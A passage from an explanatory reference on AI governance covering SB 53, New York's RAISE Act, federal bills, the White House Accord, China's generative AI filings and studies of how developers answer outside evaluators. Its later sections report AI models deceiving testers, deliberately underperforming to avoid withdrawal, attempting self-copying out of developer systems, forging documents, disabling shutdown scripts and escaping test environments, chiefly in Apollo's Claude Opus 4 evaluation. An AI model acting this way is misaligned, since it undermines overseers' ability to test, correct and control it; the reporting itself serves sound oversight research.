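Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. According to the bill's official digest, reproduced by Plural Policy, these summaries are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot request them under that law.

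The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve physical injury or a catastrophic harm that has already happened. The law also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue over whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified, since it injured nobody and began during a hacking test.

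Under SB 53, officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 they must also publish a yearly summary of incidents without identifying details. They must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need them. The law does not let them reject an assessment, order another test or stop a release. An official who noticed that a developer had overlooked a pathway could ask about it, but a weak threat model alone does not appear to break the law.

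The summaries could still alert officials to dangers from internal use. But developers write the summaries themselves, and SB 53 creates no right to inspect the underlying evidence. A reader with only a summary would have struggled to find the gaps that METR found in Anthropic's full reports.

### How implementation has gone

The argument for starting with disclosure is that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write good safety rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others (2026), says that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasons for it, and government bodies verify what they say.

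A year after the law passed, much of the verification system still had to be built. Ziosi and her co-authors write that California needs to strengthen its network of evaluators, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also discuss choices such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The study is mainly a guide for the people carrying out the law, and it does not show that an official's question has changed a developer's threat model. One of its authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which may help the office use the study's advice, and another has joined Anthropic.

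Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague agreement with them. It calls the law foundational but limited and asks whether a system based on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly enacted a stronger law. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have challenged a developer's conclusion about that risk in court by arguing that the developer's threat model had missed or underestimated a danger.

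Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amended version omits the ban but requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has not yet been enforced.

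A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish yearly reports. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience than an emergency agency in questioning companies' risk estimates, though not in judging AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's law with those of California and Illinois as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

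### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving federal officials much more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, and none has become law.

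| Proposal | Who would check the model | Could an official reject the developer's threat model? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Only indirectly, by blocking a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | In effect yes, by refusing to approve a release |
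| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | In effect yes, by applying government safety standards or blocking a release |

The FRONTIER Act would leave developers the most freedom. An official could stop a model that seemed dangerous, but would have no binding federal standard for showing that the developer's reasoning was inadequate. If the problem were less obvious, such as a doubtful assumption about attackers' skills in a risk report, the official might be able to do little more than read the reviewers' findings. The bill's July version used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026), so it could have missed efficiently trained models in the same way.

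Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. An official could therefore block a release without proving that the model was dangerous, and a developer with an unconvincing threat model would have to fix it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to new models. A written approval process would at least make clear which models need permission.

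The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The evaluators could produce their own evidence about a danger instead of relying on the developer's account. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research.

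The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give companies a financial reason to look for pathways to harm that their threat models omit, even if no official had thought of them. If a developer's agents attacked an organisation during a test, the organisation could seek compensation whether or not the developer's risk report had mentioned such an attack.

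The draft's main drawback is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and the other two proposals have none. Any bill that has not passed expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce their proposals in the new Congress.

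### The White House Accord

While Congress considers these bills, the main federal commitment to outside review is a one-page pledge. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

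Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should monitor those models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

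The external auditor's task is to assess whether the controls work, which is narrower than assessing whether the company has identified the right dangers. An auditor might confirm that a filter blocks 99% of the requests it was designed to block, but not ask whether attackers would send different ones. A conscientious auditor could interpret the task more broadly, but a company that wanted a narrow audit could cite the wording to justify one.

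The accord creates no legal duty. It says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

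The pledge originally had no dates. In early December, the White House task force on AI, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed on deadlines with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027, when each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

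These dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted. They also bring in outside auditors three years earlier than California's abandoned requirement would have. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of these deadlines requires a company to publish the auditors' findings. The task force can put political pressure on a company that falls behind. When it began work in October, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

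California's law could make part of the pledge enforceable. If a large developer promised in its published framework to have an independent auditor check its controls, failing to arrange the audit could count as breaking the framework, and the Attorney General could then seek a penalty. The developer could avoid this by leaving the promise out, or by removing it later with a published justification.

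Advocacy groups had already told the Senate that such promises were not enough. In a letter of September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others called for mandatory, independent audits and binding government standards (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary agreements go only as far as companies allow.

### Disclosure, verification and approval

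American lawmakers can go beyond voluntary review in three broad ways. They can make developers publish their assessments, have someone else check them, or require permission before a release. The ransomware example from the start of this reference shows how much these designs differ. In that example, the developer tested its filter poorly and so estimated $20 million in yearly harm, below its $50 million limit. A reviewer's better test raised the estimate to $80 million.

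Under a disclosure law such as SB 53, the developer would publish a summary of its assessment and go ahead with the release. An expert reader might notice the weak test if the summary described it in enough detail, but would have no right to run the better one. The law improves on a voluntary system by requiring every covered company, including any that would have refused a voluntary review, to publish something. It also penalizes deliberate falsehoods.

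A verification law would require the developer to give a reviewer access. Whether the reviewer found the mistake would depend on the assignment. Someone hired to confirm that the filter worked as designed could approve it, but someone asked to estimate the danger from scratch would have reason to try a different attack. Lawmakers would also have to decide what the developer must do after the review, since a developer that only has to receive the $80 million estimate can still release the model.

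An approval law would let an official refuse the release until the developer repaired the filter. The official could also question the $50 million limit, which might not be challenged through publication or an audit against the company's own rules. An approval law would add the most to voluntary review, but it would also make an official's mistakes matter most. A mistaken refusal could keep a useful model from the public, and political pressure could lead an official to approve a dangerous one.

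Approval also depends on good verification. An official who saw only the developer's $20 million estimate would probably approve the model. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to find the error, while the SAFE AI Act would assign this to the government's own evaluators.

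## China's security assessments of generative AI services

China already has something close to an approval law for chatbots. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company generally has to let officials test the chatbot with questions, and they can keep it offline until they are satisfied with its answers. The officials mostly check for forbidden content and don't ask the company for a threat model.

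### Which services must file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, and other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. According to the unofficial translation reproduced by AGORA, the rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, they do not cover internal company use, non-public research or services offered abroad. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run a powerful agent on its own computers for months without having to submit a security assessment to the CAC.

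An earlier draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before launch. The final text limits this duty to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", as the Library of Congress (2023) explains. In practice, the phrase covers even ordinary chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products sold only to businesses.

### The procedure

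The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the procedure together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. The main steps are:

1. The provider files its algorithm with the CAC. This older procedure began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and is largely a formality.
2. The provider assesses its own service against a technical standard. It submits the results with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
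3. The provider creates test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, so that officials can question the model before launch.
4. If the officials dislike the answers, the provider adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The national CAC accepts the filing and adds the service to its published list.

If an application only calls a model already on the list, its provider registers with the local office instead of submitting a full filing. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions estimates that a full filing takes three to six months and a registration takes two to three.

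Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run the tests or just forward the documents to Beijing. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced testing to other agencies, but nobody could name them, so outsiders can't judge whether these testers are competent or independent. The CAC doesn't publish its test questions, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus on content.

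### How many services get through

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 national filings and 435 local registrations for the end of 2025. So 497 services completed the national filing in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 that did so in all of 2025.

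The CAC lists only the services that succeed, so there is no published refusal rate. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again. The number of repeat rounds is unknown. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned to release them.

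Observers disagree about whether the system is a register or a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding acceptance until they felt a model was safe. Lawyers' accounts of repeated testing support Sheehan's view, at least for chatbots open to the public.

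Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, adds that some companies waited several months for a decision, while others moved from generative AI to industrial uses after seeing the requirements. Companies that switched would not appear in any count of refusals. He also argues that the burden did not stop China from largely catching up with the United States, although American companies have since regained some of their lead. This is good evidence that a country can require tests before release and still have a competitive industry. It doesn't show that the tests did no harm, because the leading companies also had talent and money that smaller ones lacked.

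A filing may contain little information about the version of a model that people are using. ChinaTalk reports that the register lists models by family, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and that it does not show most updates. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 recorded a change to only one service's filing. Companies must reassess a service themselves after an important update, but officials might not test the new version.

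### The standard behind the self-assessment

The technical standard comes from TC260, a government standards committee on cybersecurity. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) translates the first version, TC260-003, which the committee released in February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, which are among the companies under review, helped draft the successor, along with universities and state bodies that included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

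Both versions list 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism; promoting terrorism, violence or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health; defamation; invading privacy |
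| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or critical infrastructure |

The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and update them at least once a month. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing all sensitive questions.

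Under the 2024 version, the provider reports its result for each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and supplies evidence or reasons. It may hire an outside agency to do the assessment. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment must all sign the report.

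### An invented service called Lantern

Suppose a company wants to release Lantern, a text chatbot trained on 50 million documents. Its results below are invented, but the pass marks come from the 2025 standard. Data is "clean" if it contains none of the first 29 risks, and an answer is "acceptable" if it contains none of the 31 risks.

| Check | Pass mark | Lantern's first result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
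| Sample from a web forum, before collection | At most 5% illegal or harmful | 62 of 1,000 (6.2%) | Forum excluded |
| People check at least 4,000 training documents | At least 96% clean | 3,860 of 4,000 (96.5%) | Pass |
| Software checks at least 10% of the training data | At least 98% clean | 4.89 million of 5 million (97.8%) | Fail |
| People check answers to at least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 930 of 1,000 (93%) | Pass |
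| Software checks answers to at least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) | Pass |
| At least 300 questions it should refuse | At least 95% refused | 288 of 300 (96%) | Pass |
| At least 300 questions it should answer | At most 5% refused | 21 of 300 (7%) | Fail |

The company filters its training data again and raises the software result to 98.3%. It then retrains Lantern to refuse less often. Lantern now refuses 12 of the 300 questions it should answer, but it refuses only 282 (94%) of the 300 it should refuse, so it now fails that test. A third version refuses 14 of the questions it should answer and 286 of those it should refuse, which passes both tests. The company can now report that Lantern meets the requirements, and the officials can begin their own tests.

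The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together. If 50 of Lantern's 2,000 questions concern the promotion of terrorism, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. Lantern could give an unacceptable answer to every one, and to 50 other questions, and still pass with 92.5%. The refusal test gives some protection against this, because it covers the first two groups of risks and has a higher pass mark, but it also allows one failure in 20. That failure rate may be tolerable for insults, but a single useful answer about making a weapon could be enough to cause a disaster.

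### The state writes the list of harms

Chinese officials have already chosen the harms that a provider must address, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice providers write their own risk scenarios, which the AI Office can question. The Chinese provider only has to show that its service keeps the chosen harms rare enough. The standard's nearest equivalent to a threat model is a requirement that a provider "fully demonstrate" that its service is necessary, suitable and safe in each field where people will use it, with stronger protection in areas such as medicine and critical infrastructure. A provider could meet this requirement without describing any way its service could lead to a catastrophe.

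This design removes several weaknesses of voluntary review. A company can't leave out a listed harm because it is awkward, lower a pass mark shortly before a release, or legally launch a service that the rules cover without the assessment. Every covered provider faces the same minimum requirements, which makes their results easier to compare, at least for the officials who see them.

The drawback is that if the state's list omits a danger, every company works from a list that omits it. An engineer who discovers a new way to misuse a model has no obvious place to report it in the self-assessment, and an official who checks the self-assessment against the standard has no reason to ask about it. The CAC's criticism can change a model before release, since providers retune their models when officials object, but there appears to be no public case in which it changed a company's estimate of a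 severe risk.

Regulators may still have learned enough to ask harder questions. Sheehan writes that they had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, and that years of designing tests and reviewing results have made their enforcement more streamlined and reasonable. This experience would be useful if the government decided to test models for risks involving weapons or loss of control.

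### Are severe risks entering the system?

The 2024 version of the standard advised providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these dangers. The 2025 version dropped the chapter containing this advice, and its list of 31 risks does not name these dangers, although officials could fit some weapons questions under terrorism or illegal content.

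TC260 covers risks such as loss of control in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which offers guidance and does not set conditions for filing. The first version, from 2024, included loss of control only as an extreme scenario, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens that version to a declaration of goals. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that it shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The paper describes Version 2.0 as a roadmap for standards, so the risks it lists could later be included in tests.

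TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) is much more concrete. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to launch a cyberattack, which is close to what happened at Hugging Face. It also criticises closed models' safeguards for being hard for outsiders to audit. These passages would be a good starting point for a threat model, but the CAC doesn't appear to require providers to submit one based on them.

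In a 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the American AI safety nonprofit MIRI. However, a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, so people close to the government are testing for at least one severe risk outside the filing system.

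An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it sets no tests for particular dangers. In May, the CAC and two other agencies issued policy opinions on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as China's first systematic policy on agents and a step beyond the earlier focus on filing and content. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) also lists new measures on services that imitate human interaction, which address a different concern from catastrophic misuse.

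The courts may give developers another reason to look for dangers themselves. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to harm caused by generative AI software. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company that had never considered an obvious way its system could cause harm might therefore find it harder to defend itself in court.

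AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports from November, describes plans for new legislation and for safety standards that would apply from development onwards. These could close the gap for models in internal use, but the reports give no timetable.

Voluntary work by Chinese laboratories has so far come mostly from outside the leading companies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. It covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and sets "red lines" for unacceptable dangers and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The framework is much closer to the safety frameworks of American developers than to the CAC's list. The laboratory also helped draft TC260-003.

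*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing. The essay argues that published safety policies, which the leading Chinese companies still lacked, would serve the government's stated goals, and that the government already has the tools to require them. If the CAC asked for a safety policy with each filing, its officials could examine the company's own account of severe risks, but only for services offered to the public.

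## Counts of how developers responded to outside findings

Individual cases cannot show how often developers act on outside findings, because companies and reviewers mostly choose which cases to publicise, and both have reasons to prefer cases that ended in a fix. Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to count responses across the industry in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on November 18, 2026. For 86% of the findings they classed as significant risks, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response.

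### From 1,120 findings to 154

The researchers examined 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about the most advanced models. From these, they selected 211 adverse findings that were based on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

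Using the developers' frameworks is fair to the companies, which can hardly claim that nobody in the industry takes the danger seriously. But the count could miss a hazard that no framework mentions. It is therefore better evidence of how companies respond to dangers they already recognise than of how they respond when a reviewer points out a pathway they missed.

Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They found an adequate public response to 25 of these and none to the other 154. An adequate response had to be a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly credit the outside finding.

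These conditions are demanding. Suppose an evaluator reports that a filter misses dangerous requests when users split them into pieces. If the company announces that it has "strengthened its safeguards", the response is too vague to count. If it describes a new filter for split requests but credits its own staff, the response lacks attribution. If it thanks the evaluator but blocks only the five requests quoted in the report, reasonable people could disagree about whether the response is proportionate. A private email announcing a complete repair would not count, although the repair would protect the public just as well.

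The researchers also looked for responses from policymakers and found documented uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%). Only one case involved binding action, which is less surprising given that few authorities had the power to bind a developer for most of the period.

### How far private repairs could move the figure

The Belfer Center researchers conclude that public evidence is limited that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways others can attribute and verify. They do not claim that companies ignored 86% of the findings. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, for example because a detailed description could help attackers find similar flaws.

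If companies kept some repairs private, the 25 documented ones are only part of the total:

total repairs = 25 ÷ (1 − share of repairs kept private)

The table applies this formula to the 179 significant findings. The shares in the first column are assumptions, because nobody outside the companies knows the actual share.

| Share of repairs kept private | Total repairs | Findings without a repair | Share without a repair |
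|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 154 | 86% |
| Half | 50 | 129 | 72% |
| Two-thirds | 75 | 104 | 58% |
| Three-quarters | 100 | 79 | 44% |
| Four-fifths | 125 | 54 | 30% |

The 86% figure would fall below half only if companies had made at least 65 repairs privately, or about 72% of all their repairs. That is possible, but even if half of their repairs were private, they would still have left most of the significant findings unrepaired. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that many findings led to no repair is fairly robust.

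The figure may also overstate inaction for reasons other than private repairs. A company may have found and fixed the same flaw before the outside report appeared, and so have no reason to credit the report. It may have replaced the model by then. A finding from August 2026 also had at most three and a half months to draw a public response before the study came out.

Some companies may not have responded to a finding because they never heard about it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers do not report the flaws they discover, or tell only one developer when the same flaw affects several. This probably matters less for commissioned evaluators, who have a contact inside the company, than for academics, who may publish a paper and assume the developer will read it.

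The counts can also overstate developers' responses to outside findings. A company can describe a repair that doesn't work, and the definition of a response does not require anyone to test the repair. If five of the 25 documented repairs had failed, the share of findings without a working repair would rise from 86% to 89%. A company might also credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, perhaps to maintain a good relationship.

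### Findings missing from the count

The researchers could count only published findings, and including unpublished ones could raise or lower the share of problems without a repair. For example, another 100 significant problems that evaluators found but kept private would lower that share to 55% if companies had repaired all of them, or raise it to 91% if they had repaired none.

There are reasons to expect some of each. Britain's AI Security Institute tries to leave enough time to report its results to the developer before a release, according to *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. If the developer repairs a flaw at that stage, the institute may have nothing alarming left to publish. In 2025 the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen private reports that led to repairs. The 1,120 could not include any finding that appeared only in those reports.

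Developers can also keep a finding private because it is embarrassing, for example by withdrawing from a review before publication. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) scored five companies on whether they had committed not to interfere with the findings of outsiders who search for unknown risks, and all five scored zero. Some evaluators have since negotiated better terms, but most of the period Casper and his co-authors studied predates those agreements.

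For some outside tests, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the company wrote its own summary of the evaluator's main findings. Such a summary can be accurate but omit a finding the evaluator would have included. Other problems remain undiscovered because testing is risky for outside evaluators. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered them comprehensive protection and developers' policies often discouraged such research.

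The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

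SemiAnalysis's figures suggest a problem with ranking companies by how often they respond to criticism, although SemiAnalysis counted test results rather than responses. A secretive developer gives outsiders less to examine, so it may have fewer unanswered findings than an open one. Outsiders can test a downloadable model without permission, but they cannot easily check how its developer assessed it. A fair ranking would therefore also have to show how much outside testing each company allowed.

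### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

An evaluator can try to influence a release directly by advising against it. In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to find out whether an early version of Claude Opus 4 was able and willing to commit sabotage. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied and was more proactive in trying to subvert its developers' intentions. The model sometimes kept up the deception when testers asked follow-up questions, and it could deliberately do badly when it learned that a high score would lead its developer to withdraw it.

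Apollo thought this version was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it was weaker than two older Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. But it deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against using it inside or outside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its system card for Claude 4, and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also reported it.

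The most striking behaviour included attempts to write self-spreading malicious programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes to future copies of the model. Apollo Research believed that these attempts would probably have failed. Its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* illustrates such behaviour with extracts from two transcripts, one of which contains both the forged documents and a self-restoring program. These examples are good evidence of what the model could do, but not of how often it did it.

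Anthropic publicly released a later version, which was consistent with Apollo's advice, but it is much less clear that the advice was the cause. Anthropic wrote that the findings largely matched what its own staff had seen, and that it had not yet corrected the main fault in the version Apollo tested. It may have planned to correct that fault before the release anyway. Anthropic also didn't say in its reply whether it had stopped using the early version internally, which was the other half of Apollo's advice.

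Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based partly on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, it believed that the model behaved roughly like others already in use. But it admitted to a related fault. If the model believed that it had already begun a workable attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's systems, it would generally continue. Anthropic tried to correct this very late in training, but most of the behaviour remained. Anthropic was not greatly worried, because it thought that its own security would stop such an attempt and that the model rarely started one.

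In *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer with experience of IT audits criticized the lack of a retest, arguing that auditors should test a repaired system again to confirm the repair and check for new faults. The writer also worried that Apollo had spent its limited time on faults that were easy to find and so missed subtler ones. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to ask for outside feedback, but not to get outside approval.

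A commenter replied that the model could not have caused a catastrophe, so it made more sense for Anthropic to fix the problem as well as it could and publish what it learned than to delay the release for another audit. Apollo's view of the model's abilities supports the commenter's claim about the size of the danger. But the critic is right that readers had to trust Anthropic's account of the fix, and this will matter more with models capable of serious harm.

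### Criticism that developers rejected

Developers seldom give public reasons for rejecting outside criticism. The clearest case is OpenAI's review of gpt-oss, in which the company declined three urgent recommendations and explained why. In its reply to Apollo, Anthropic partly rejected the criticism, accepting that the behaviour was worrying but giving reasons to doubt that it would be common in ordinary use.

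One reason was that Apollo used system prompts telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a company or customer gives a model before a conversation starts. None of the tests used a typical one asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Anthropic therefore attributed the behaviour largely to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions.

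This point is fair for ordinary conversations but weaker for misuse, because customers can write their own system prompts and some will write reckless ones. Anthropic called this obedience the most concerning problem in its own testing. While investigating it, the company found it had accidentally left out the only training dataset that included harmful system prompts. Apollo's tests had therefore exposed a real fault, even if their instructions were unusual.

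Anthropic also objected that details such as the invented company "SocialMedia Co." made the tests artificial, which left the absolute level of risk uncertain. Artificial tests can still be useful for comparing models, as Anthropic accepted when it called the dramatic increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

The Belfer Center study counts only mitigations as responses, so it would count neither silence nor a well-argued refusal to mitigate. Some refusals are correct because reviewers make mistakes, so even a very conscientious company would probably leave some findings without a mitigation.

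### Four kinds of outcome

Outside criticism can change a developer's wording, evidence, safeguards or release decisions. The Belfer Center study's definition of a response mainly covers safeguards, along with release decisions that restrict access. It omits much of the work of checking a threat model. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists three forms of outside assessment, including methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk. A successful methodology review might lead to a better test but no new safeguard, and so would not count as a response under the study's definition.

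| What changed | What this means | What the public record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The developer describes the risk or its evidence differently | Changes to both of Anthropic's sabotage reports after METR's comments |
| Evidence | The developer corrects a fact, adds data or improves a test | A few well-described cases, including several of the 11 recommendations (out of 22) that OpenAI acted on for gpt-oss |
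| Safeguard | The developer repairs a filter, retrains the model or restricts access | Responses to 25 of 179 significant findings in the Belfer Center study; repairs after British and American government tests |
| Release decision | The developer cancels, delays or limits a release | No clear case in which a developer credits an outside finding; Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 comes closest |

These figures can't be turned into comparable rates because the study covers the whole industry, while the evidence on wording comes from one reviewer's work with one company. The categories also overlap. For example, when Anthropic corrected its answer to METR about pressure on Opus 4's reasoning, it changed both the evidence and the text of its report.

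Some changes are also easier to see than others. A reviewer can find a change of wording by comparing two drafts, but if a company abandons a model after a private warning, the public may never learn that the model existed. Outsiders may therefore have influenced more release decisions than are recorded. OpenAI, however, slowed its release of Astra because of its own doubts about the model.

Changes of wording are the easiest for a company to make and protect people the least. They can still matter when they show that a risk is closer to a threshold than the company had implied. But in the listed cases of changed wording and evidence, the developer kept its overall conclusion about the risk.

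Developers could make future counts more informative by answering each finding in public. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company publish which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible for them and when it expects to finish, and then post regular progress updates. Longpre and Appel propose a standard form for reporting flaws and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company. With both in place, researchers could distinguish findings a company rejected from those it never received. A company that needed to keep a fix secret could state only that it had made one and let the evaluator confirm that it worked.

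## Who pays and chooses the reviewer, and what difference it makes

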